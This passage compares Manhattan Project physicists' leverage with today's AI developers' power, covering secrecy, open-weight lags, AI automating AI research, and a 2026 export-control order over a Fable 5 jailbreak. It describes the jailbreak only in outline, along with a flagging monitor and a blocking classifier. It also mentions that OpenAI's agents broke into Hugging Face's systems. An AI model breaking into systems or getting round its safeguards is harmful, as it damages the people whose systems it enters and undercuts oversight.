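The Atomic Energy Commission ordered its scientists not to discuss even the unclassified technical aspects of the hydrogen bomb, according to Physics Today's *H-Bomb Talk Restricted* (1950). When Bethe wrote an article for Scientific American asking the country to reconsider the bomb, the commission made the magazine cut several sentences and burn 3,000 printed copies. The editor, Gerard Piel, said that some of the deleted information had already been published. He then told The New York Times about the cuts, and its front-page story caused a national sensation, as Scientific American later recounted. The publicity probably gained Bethe readers, but a less famous author with a more timid editor might have given up.

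Outsiders could work out secret details of the bomb without a leak. In *A tale of openness and secrecy*, Wellerstein (2012) describes nine young scientists at the University of Pennsylvania who had spent the war on radar. From published papers and the Smyth Report, they worked out that a bomb could be set off by squeezing its core evenly from all sides, which was how the Nagasaki bomb worked. An official accused them of having seen secret reports because they knew the word "implosion", and one of them replied that it was in the dictionary. They had no clearances and had signed nothing, but they agreed to drop the passage on implosion after the War Department said it would otherwise send their publisher an objection.

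The American monopoly on the bomb lasted 49 months, from the test of July 1945 to the Soviet test of August 1949. Spies helped shorten it, though the Federation of Atomic Scientists had argued from the start that Soviet physicists could discover the remaining secrets themselves. The government did not declassify the idea of implosion until 1951, when prosecutors needed it as evidence in the atomic spying trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. So for about a year and a half after the Soviet test, American physicists could not openly discuss a method that the Soviet Union had already mastered. Secrecy by then did little to keep the method from Moscow, but it still gave the government control over its own scientists.

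### How much AI knowledge is public?

People often contrast this with AI because they think its methods are published, which is true of basic architectures, the general designs of models. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's leading language models, in 2017. Like the nuclear physics that Groves left in the Smyth Report, this knowledge is important and already widespread, but far from enough to build the technology.

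The leading AI firms used to publish much of how they trained their models, including what data they used, how much computing power they spent and how they refined the models afterwards. Now they mostly don't. OpenAI left the size, data and computing power of GPT-4 out of its 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, and two days later GPT-5, which it kept closed. The research group Epoch AI marks its data on gpt-oss-120b "confident" and its data on GPT-5 "speculative".

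Publishing a model's weights goes further than publishing a paper because it gives away the working model. Nuclear weapons had no real equivalent, since even a complete set of bomb drawings was useless without plutonium or enriched uranium. However, the weights don't show how the developer trained the model, so a government that downloads them can use the model but doesn't gain the ability to make its successor.

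The last kind of knowledge is practical know-how, such as which promising ideas fail at large scale or how to rescue a training run that has gone wrong. Little of it is written up. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) observes that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar test scores. Unpublished know-how may be one reason, though feedback from millions of paying users could also explain the difference.

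Firms still publish many papers. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted 2,157 on generative AI from five leading companies between January 2020 and March 2025. The safety papers of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each drew far more citations than those of any of the six American universities in the study. But Strauss and colleagues also describe company findings as "increasingly kept internal", and only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems in actual use, such as medical advice or persuasion, compared with 6% of the universities' papers. The data end in March 2025, so they can't show how much more the firms have come to withhold since.

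In 1940 Szilard suggested paying young physicists extra for giving up publication, because they needed papers to make their names. The arrangement at AI companies is partly similar, since they pay their researchers very well and keep the results.

### How long a lead lasts

The gap between open-weight and closed models gives a rough idea of how quickly a developer's advantage spreads, whether through papers, imitation or independent work. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months, compared with three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025. This method favours open models because it counts one as having caught up unless the closed model is clearly ahead. If the open model must score higher, the gap is six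 months.

That is still the latest overall estimate, but newer ones cover hacking ability, which governments care about a lot. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the hacking gap at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed US models, but did not estimate the gap in months. All these figures may be too low, because Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests that their developers could not prepare for, and that closed firms don't always release their best models.

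Even a gap of seven months is much shorter than one of 49. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, three weeks before its break with the Pentagon. By June, GLM-5.2 performed about as well on AISI's narrow hacking tasks, though not on its longer ones. A customer who wanted only Claude's February capabilities could therefore get some of them a few months later without asking Anthropic. The Pentagon would have obvious reasons not to run a Chinese model, but others are less reluctant. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the American company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

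A developer can renew its lead by releasing a better model before others catch up. A researcher who leaves a frontier developer, however, soon knows mainly how it trained its old models. A physicist who left Los Alamos in 1945 still knew in 1950 how an atomic bomb worked, but he couldn't bargain with that knowledge because he could neither sell nor publish it. A developer can bargain by selling or withholding access to its model, but only until others catch up. The spread of knowledge therefore leaves the developer with short-lived leverage, which is still more than the physicists had, and leaves its former employees with little.

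### Who can contradict the builders?

Published knowledge also creates experts who don't work for the builders. In 1949 an uncleared physicist who doubted Teller's claims about the hydrogen bomb could not check them. Today a university researcher can study an open-weight model in detail and test most closed ones by paying for access. Governments have their own testers in AISI and CAISI. So the developers are not the only source of expert advice, and an official who dislikes a warning from Anthropic can probably find a respected scientist who disagrees with it.

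Independent experts make a developer less necessary as an adviser, but they can make an honest one more persuasive by confirming its findings. Leicht worried that opponents discount a firm's findings once it uses them to argue for a policy. They have less excuse when somebody else finds the same thing. For example, AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever measured. A sceptical minister has more reason to believe that report than either company's announcement.

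Both builders and critics can also speak in public. Coxon needed no official's permission to warn about AI, and neither did the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Confidentiality terms limit the details that staff can give, but they don't stop anyone from learning that a dispute exists. Such openness would have greatly helped the opponents of the hydrogen bomb. Wang argues that the physicists won when they campaigned openly, which suggests that freedom to speak may matter more than exclusive knowledge, at least for employees, who have no product to withhold.

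One could object that insiders still have an advantage, but that it now comes from unreleased models instead of the laboratory's physics. For weeks or months before outsiders can test a model, the developer's staff may be the only people who know what it can do. Even after release, only the company has the full record of how people use the model and how it fails. Strauss and colleagues think this makes it nearly impossible for outsiders to verify safety claims.

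The objection is largely right about firms. A developer with an alarming unreleased model has information officials want and, unlike Oppenheimer, can choose whom to tell. But this advantage is temporary, and it is hard to use in an argument because outsiders cannot confirm what the firm says. Governments are also trying to examine models themselves. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for hacking risk. The objection is much weaker for employees, who may know about a dangerous model and be unable to describe it. Their position is close to that of the cleared physicists in 1949, except that the physicists' committee had a right to report to the commission.

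### Could the government classify AI research?

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call research classification a sound policy for restricting dangerous AI and treat the Atomic Energy Act as a reasonable precedent, but they also explain why courts might strike down such a policy. The First Amendment clearly protects academic research and probably protects commercial research too, perhaps less strongly. A rule that stops researchers from publishing would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens. Courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional, and the government can overcome that presumption only by showing that the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

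It would be hard to show this for most AI papers. A better way to train models might contribute to a disaster, but only after somebody spent a lot of money applying it and several other things went wrong. The nuclear precedent is also weaker than it looks, because the courts have barely tested it. Quist finds only one case in which the government sued to stop a private party from publishing Restricted Data. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred The Progressive, a magazine, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, and the government dropped the case once essentially the same information appeared elsewhere. Most people had complied, including the Pennsylvania scientists, Scientific American and four companies that stopped private research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s at the commission's request. Anthropic's lawsuits suggest that a frontier AI developer might not comply as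 readily.

The government could more easily control the release of a model's weights. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, which are closer to a working machine than to an explanation. They expect courts to accept a licensing system for releasing models if it has proper safeguards, though Congress would have to pass a law first. The government can also classify AI work that it pays for and controls, as it does with other military research. A private company's own ideas would be harder to control. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (U.S. House of Representatives, 1980) covers precedents in Restricted Data, invention secrecy and public cryptography. But invention secrecy orders apply to patent applications, so they would not stop a company from publishing a paper about a method it had never tried to patent.

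A licensing rule for weights might suit the closed firms. They don't publish their best weights anyway, and if American rivals could not publish theirs, each closed model would stay scarce for longer. Full classification of research would be worse for them. A firm would need official permission to explain its own work, and a researcher who lost his clearance would be shut out of classified work at every company, as Oppenheimer was from weapons work. Classification would also silence American critics far more effectively than foreign competitors. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, could go on publishing, and its models might be the best ones that an American without a clearance could openly examine.

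## How easily can the builders be replaced?

A threat to resign worries an employer only if a replacement would be slow to find or bad at the job. In 1943 nobody could quickly have replaced the physicists who understood how to build a bomb, but by 1970 the United States had far more physicists than jobs for them. AI researchers are scarce now, and companies pay some of them enormous sums. But the models these researchers build can already do part of their work, which has no parallel in nuclear history.

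### How scarce the physicists were

The American Physical Society, the physicists' main professional body, had fewer than 4,000 members in 1940, and American universities awarded fewer than 200 physics doctorates a year. The Manhattan Project also had to compete with other war work for physicists. By one common estimate, the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology employed about a fifth of the country's physicists at its height.

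Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943 with around a hundred scientists. More than 2,000 people worked in the laboratory by the summer of 1945, but many were technicians or drafted soldiers, and the trained physicists probably numbered in the hundreds. Bethe's theoretical division had eight groups by 1945, so only nine people, Bethe and the group leaders, directed most of the calculations of whether a bomb would explode and how well.

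Even these people turned out to be replaceable one at a time. Oppenheimer wanted Rabi as his associate director, but Rabi preferred to stay with radar and disliked the idea that centuries of physics should lead to a weapon of mass destruction. Los Alamos went ahead without him, and he visited as a consultant. In 1944 Teller, who led one of Bethe's groups, would not take on the heavy calculations for implosion because he wanted to work on the hydrogen bomb. Rudolf Peierls, who had arrived with a team of scientists from Britain, took over the work. (The British team also included Fuchs, so the replacement proved expensive in another way.)

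Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, left in October 1945. Norris Bradbury, a physicist and naval officer, succeeded him and ran the laboratory for 25 years. Los Alamos never had to replace dozens of leading scientists at once, and it would surely have struggled to do so.

### How the government reduced its dependence

After the war, the government paid for a great expansion of physics. Every university subject was growing, but physics grew twice as fast as any other, according to the historian David Kaiser in *American Physics in the Cold War*. His article *Cold War Requisitions* (2002) traces much of this growth to a belief that the country needed a reserve of physicists for the next war. Smyth, who had written the official history of the bomb and then joined the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in 1951 about stockpiling and rationing scientists.

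The expansion took a long time to produce a surplus. *Scientific manpower*, published in Physics Today in the early 1950s, describes a meeting where employers could talk to physicists interested in a new job, of whom there were only about 130. By 1968 universities were awarding more than 1,500 physics doctorates a year, and nearly 1,000 applicants competed for 253 advertised jobs at the American Physical Society's annual meeting, according to a history published by Optica. Two years later, 1,010 people competed for 63 jobs at another of the society's meetings. Kaiser (2012) compares the rise and fall in student numbers to a speculative bubble.

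The later surplus of physicists probably does not explain their loss of influence. They lost the argument over the hydrogen bomb in 1950, and Oppenheimer lost his clearance in 1954, both while physicists were still in short supply. Scarcity did not protect them, because enough of their colleagues were willing to do the work. The surplus probably made dissent riskier for a young physicist with no other job offers, but a senior adviser with a secure post had less to fear.

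The Livermore laboratory gave the government an alternative to Los Alamos. It opened in September 1952 as a branch of Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley, under a 30-year-old director, Herbert York. Its first two nuclear tests, in 1953, were embarrassing failures, and one was too weak to destroy all of its test tower. By 1960, though, the Navy was deploying a Livermore warhead on its new Polaris missiles. If the government disliked one laboratory's proposal, it could now ask the other, but it had needed about eight years to get a substitute this good.

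Livermore came too late to matter for the hydrogen bomb, because Los Alamos tested the first full-scale device in November 1952. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had worked out the design principle early in 1951, but Teller left Los Alamos that autumn after Bradbury chose someone else to lead the work. Although nobody could have replaced Teller and Ulam before they had the idea, other people could finish the device without Teller once the two had explained it.

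A second supplier helps the state much less when both suppliers want the same thing. In 1978 the directors of the two nuclear weapons laboratories, Harold Agnew and Roger Batzel, warned President Jimmy Carter against a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Carter backed away from the idea. Agnew later took credit for changing Carter's mind, perhaps too much, since the armed forces also opposed a ban. Still, this is one of the better examples of weapons builders using the state's continuing need for them as leverage over policy.

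### How scarce AI researchers are

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020) cites estimates of the AI "talent pool" ranging from 22,400 to 300,000 people. Frontier developers compete for a much smaller group. Reuters reported in 2025 that estimates of the number of elite researchers ranged from a few dozen to about a thousand. These are guesses that depend on who counts as elite, but even the highest is well below the number of American physicists in 1940.

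Pay offers are better evidence of scarcity, because a company loses money if it gets them wrong. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times later reported that Meta offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years after he turned down half as much. Few people got such offers, but The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Los Alamos, by contrast, generally paid academics in line with their university salaries.

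Meta's offer implies that the company expected the next best candidate to be worth much less. It does not show that Deitke could have persuaded Meta to adopt a safety policy the company disliked. A company that loses people at these prices can recover, and founders who lack voting control seem about as replaceable as Oppenheimer was in 1945. In 2024 OpenAI lost Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its chief scientist, and Mira Murati, its chief technology officer. At least eight of its researchers left for Meta in the summer of 2025, and OpenAI still released GPT-5 that August.

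AI researchers can move to rival firms, and some firms attract more of them than others. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, found in 2025 that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. If Anthropic's reputation for safety explains part of this, other firms lose engineers by looking careless. But Anthropic was also growing fast, and engineers may have expected its shares to do better.

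This freedom is weaker for foreign nationals, on whom American AI depends heavily. The research group MacroPolo found that in 2022, people with undergraduate degrees from China made up 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions, slightly more than those with American undergraduate degrees. An employee on an H-1B visa, a common temporary permit for skilled workers, generally has 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or leave the country. Someone in that position might well hesitate to quarrel publicly with an employer, even if many other companies want to hire them. The Manhattan Project also relied on foreigners. Fermi was legally an enemy alien until October 1942, weeks before he started up the first reactor.

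### Belfield's argument about bargaining power

In 2020, scarcity looked like a strong source of influence for AI workers. Belfield opens his paper with a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, that "researchers individually have a lot of power" because there are too few of them. Belfield argues that each side's bargaining power depends on how much it can harm the other by not agreeing, and how well it can withstand the harm to itself. AI companies needed highly skilled people to keep their products running, could not easily replace them, and could not operate with a skeleton staff. Specialists with little experience were earning $300,000 to $500,000 a year, and many could afford to quit.

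Belfield's evidence includes the Google protest against Project Maven and a boycott, both in 2018. In April of that year, 50 researchers refused to collaborate with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared that its new centre with an arms company would develop autonomous weapons. KAIST soon said that it would not work on such weapons. Belfield calls AI workers "veto players", meaning that the government and company managers could not bring about widespread military AI work without the workers' agreement. He also cites a small British survey in which 16% of people in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all tech workers.

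He was cautious about the workers' future influence. He noted that few tech workers were unionized and that confidentiality agreements limited what they could say, even after they left. More students were studying the field, so the supply of workers might catch up with demand. Companies might also move from research to routine implementation, which less skilled people could do. A larger workforce, whose members had not all met at the same small conferences, might find it harder to act together.

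Pay in 2025 suggests that demand still exceeded supply, at least for top researchers, so the economic part of Belfield's argument held up better than he feared. The political part has held up less well. Three of Anthropic's rivals had agreements with the Pentagon by early 2026, and Google had dropped its promise on weapons. If employees still had a veto over military work, they either did not use it or disagreed about when to use it. Belfield had raised the risk of disagreement by asking whether the AI community would stay cohesive, but his list of threats did not include AI doing the researchers' jobs.

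### How much of the research AI can do

Frontier developers have published several measurements of this, each made in a different way.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Anthropic: Claude now leads 26% of its internal AI research and development") describes how Anthropic tried to measure AI's contribution to all the work of developing a model. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026, and sorted them into categories, with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude evaluator rated the tasks on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

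AI "leads" a task on this scale if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. No category was fully autonomous, but Claude was at least collaborating on more than 90% of the work. The index weights tasks by human working time, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Claude rated its own work, so the result could contain errors that an outside rater would notice.

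OpenAI asked the narrower question of how often its agents succeed at the tasks researchers choose to give them. It estimated that in October the agents finished, without human intervention, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September, describes how it made such estimates. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish. The mix of tasks changed, so the rise may partly reflect researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

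Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, found that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer them or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. That October, the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Yet by 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was describing AI's help in building better AI as a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

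These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the three companies, which could be at a similar stage but count the same work differently. If an engineer gives an agent a broad instruction, reads the result and approves it, Anthropic would probably count that task towards the 26% that AI leads. Google might count the engineer as having steered the change, which would put it among the 88%.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% CI: 1.5 to 2.8). It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, according to a summary by Globaia, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. But the gain came mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant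 contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

METR had unusual access to internal data and staff, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore have to accept much of METR's assessment without seeing the evidence for it.

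### What automation does to employees

A rough calculation shows why the researchers still matter. If Claude took over 26% of the human working time completely, and nothing else changed, the staff could finish the same work in 74% of the time, a speed-up of about 1.35 (1 / 0.74). METR's figures imply that AI had raised the pace of model improvement to about 1.7 times the old rate (80% of the extra 0.9, added to 1). The two measures are not strictly comparable, since one is of hours saved and the other of how fast models improve. But the gap fits METR's view that much of the benefit comes from people working with AI, and losing such people would still set a developer back.

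Automation might strengthen some researchers' position for a while. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects those tasks to become the bottlenecks. According to its September report, people still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. A researcher with good judgment about what to try next could be harder to replace when directing dozens of agents than when working alone.

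Competition between firms also protects employees' leverage. If AI doubles everyone's output and half of a company's researchers walk out, the company can still work at its old pace, but its rivals will be working twice as fast. For a firm that cares mainly about staying ahead, the walkout is nearly as serious a threat as it would have been without the AI gains.

This protection lasts only while the remaining staff can do something the models can't, and the models may also develop good judgment. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose the next step as well as a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. One OpenAI researcher said they had "no confidence" that their edge in ideas would last.

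Junior and support staff are already in a weaker position. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments had fewer visitors in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. In a survey of 101 people at the company, the median respondent would have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to frontier agents. It is hard to imagine Bethe trading 40% of his physicists for any machine available in 1944, though the survey question was hypothetical and respondents didn't have to choose which colleagues to lose.

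Fewer employees would also mean fewer people who could notice something alarming and object. At Anthropic, a monitoring system flags about 100,000 agent conversations a week for further checks and sends about 50 of them to human reviewers, IT之家 reported. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed outside evaluators with access like that of the company's own risk teams. These evaluators might notice problems in employees' place, but they could not threaten to stop doing the research.

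### What it does to firms and founders

Founders need their staff's cooperation as well as votes. Altman got his job back in 2023 because almost everyone at OpenAI was prepared to leave with him, and staff could use the same threat against a future chief executive who loses their confidence. If AI did most of the research, a founder with secure voting control could ignore such a threat. Premise 4 of the seat-at-the-table argument, that builders who care about safety will use their influence for it, would then depend on the consciences of a handful of people.

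The firm itself may gain leverage over the state. Replacing Los Alamos would have taken physicists, a site and several years. To replace a frontier developer now, a government would have to match both the firm's researchers and the unreleased models that help them. If better models make research faster, the leading firm can widen its lead, and a threat to withhold its next model becomes more serious. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point as recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help, and notes that Anthropic has not reached it.

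That conclusion depends on the lead growing. OpenAI and Google also use their models for research, so the Pentagon might still find several suppliers at about the same level. The firm could also become easier to replace as its model does more of the work. The Army could not have copied Bethe, but anyone who obtained a model's weights and enough computing power could run many copies of an AI researcher.

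### Computing power as the scarcer input

People were not the largest expense of the Manhattan Project. Los Alamos accounted for only about 4% of the cost, and no number of physicists could have made a bomb without the uranium and plutonium from the government's factories.

Computing power plays a similar role in AI, except that private companies own it. OpenAI calls it a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. In a small example from its September report, new security rules restricted work on the company's Astra models in August 2026, and the computing power allocated to their training experiments fell by 59.2% in a week. Work on other models absorbed about 85% of the difference, so OpenAI's researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting for computing power.

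Agents also use a lot of computing power. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. Over a year of 250 working days, that would be $600,000, more than the pay Belfield quoted for a specialist with little experience. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices, but an employer can now reasonably consider whether to spend its next million dollars on another person or on more agents for its existing staff.

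The supply of AI labour also grows much faster than the supply of people. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Because newer chips are especially good at running agents, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that pace, it would grow eightfold in about 16 months, while universities took almost three decades to raise the yearly number of American physics doctorates by roughly as much. Epoch AI expects the growth in agent capacity to slow, however.

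Computing power remains scarce despite growth on this scale, because developers keep finding uses for more. The growth has also made it harder for dissatisfied researchers to leave and start a competing company. Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, raised $124 million in their first funding round in 2021, which was enough to begin competing. Murati's Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in 2025, an unusually large sum for a start-up without a product, but only about 0.2% of what Anthropic has since committed to spend, nearly all of it on computing.

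## Can the state take control of private AI systems anyway?

A developer's money, staff and lead over its rivals give it leverage only while it controls its models. The physicists lost control of the atomic bomb as soon as they finished it. In the summer of 1945 a team from Los Alamos assembled the two bombs on Tinian, the Pacific island the bombers flew from, and the Army Air Forces dropped them. A scientist who changed his mind that week could have stopped the bombing only by sabotage.

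For a while after the war, the armed forces depended on specialists to keep the stockpile usable. Each early bomb had a neutron source containing polonium, which loses half its strength every 138 days, and only a trained team could assemble a plutonium bomb. The Army responded by training its own assembly teams. By then the 1946 Act had made bomb material a state monopoly, so discontented specialists could not set up their own operation elsewhere.

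### What hosting gives a developer

Most customers of a frontier developer never receive the model weights. They send requests over the internet to computers that the developer owns or rents, and get back answers. The developer can therefore refuse a customer, look for misuse, change the model or withdraw it. For example, *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) quotes a source as saying that Anthropic acted quickly when the US government asked it in spring 2026 to cut off a telecommunications company's access to its Mythos model. A hosted model is much like an imaginary bomb that stops working without its maker's monthly service, whereas Los Alamos could not have cut off access to a real one.

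The Pentagon is a partial exception because it used copies of Claude delivered through Amazon's top secret cloud and software from the defence contractor Palantir. A government could go further and demand the model's weights. It could then run as many copies as its computers allowed, but it would still need somebody to train the next model.

Hosting also makes a model easier for the state to shut down. A government can stop a hosted model by ordering a single company to turn it off, but it would have to find every copy of an open-weight model to recall it.

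### The export-control order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable, the public version, had much stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got round some of its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

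Anthropic missed the government's 90-minute deadline to take both models down, although people sometimes describe what happened as a 90-minute shutdown. A source at the company told Axios that the government set the deadline in a call at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The formal order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users lost access by about 10 p.m., nine hours after the call and less than five after the letter.

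The letter required Anthropic to get a government licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The two sides gave different accounts of that Friday. The Anthropic source said the call came without warning or any detail about the threat, and that the company had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model and had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Another official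 blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

Sacks and Anthropic also disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said it essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. After two weeks of tests, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that the model had in one case also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model the company tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

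On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger technical argument. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. The researchers had asked the kind of question that people defending a system would ask. The government has not published evidence to the contrary. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and officials may have worried less about this jailbreak than about what the next one might let a model with Mythos's abilities do.

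Trust between the two sides was also low before Amazon called. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users the government had already approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. If so, the jailbreak probably determined the timing of the policy more than the policy itself.

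### Was the order lawful?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, with which it can privately notify one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export, effective immediately. It had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of this letter unprecedented. The United States had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

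The legal question is whether letting a foreign national use Fable counts as exporting it. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the legal framework as at least plausible on its face and distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control.

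| What counts as the export | Foreigners affected | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Employees who work with them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers, such as working attack code | Users who get past the safeguards | The letter named the models and no particular kind of answer |
| Any use of the running model | All users and employees | Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules |

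Anthropic understood the order in the last and broadest sense. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the letter after Bloomberg published it. One of the provisions that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, yet he restricted every foreign national. The essay also considers a better argument for the government, that foreign companies can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained of this. But export rules exempt releases of finished software to foreigners inside the country, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct its source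 code. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make releasing software an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of copying should make using a model one.

A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. Anthropic complied and negotiated. It had less to gain from suing than it had in its dispute with the Pentagon, because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the statute that companies normally use to challenge an agency. Anthropic could mainly have argued that the order was unconstitutional or that Commerce had exceeded its powers. A lawsuit might also have been too slow. Anthropic had waited more than three weeks for its first injunction against the Pentagon, and Fable was back on sale in less than three.

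### What Anthropic agreed to

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In his announcement, Lutnick referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks" the models now presented (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

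Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, and it blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised designated government partners access to its most capable models and their safeguards before release, so that they could test both. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, to show them its reports on malicious users before publication, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. The two sides had already been doing some of this work for nearly two years. Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

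The announcement lists promises by Anthropic and none by the government, though Anthropic did avoid one demand. Officials had reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think is impossible for any current model, but they settled for much less. Anthropic also had a reason to compromise, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It was preparing to go public, and investors would worry about a product that the government could turn off at will.

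### Licensing in practice

While Fable was still offline, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the government's first such request to an American company before a release. OpenAI agreed and, according to Fortune (2026), began a limited preview on 26 June, gave the government the partners' names and described the arrangement as voluntary.

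OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after saying that the government had approved the release. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told CNBC of a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent, and said that OpenAI had made many changes during the talks. The White House denied giving approval. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that companies alone decide when to release their models.

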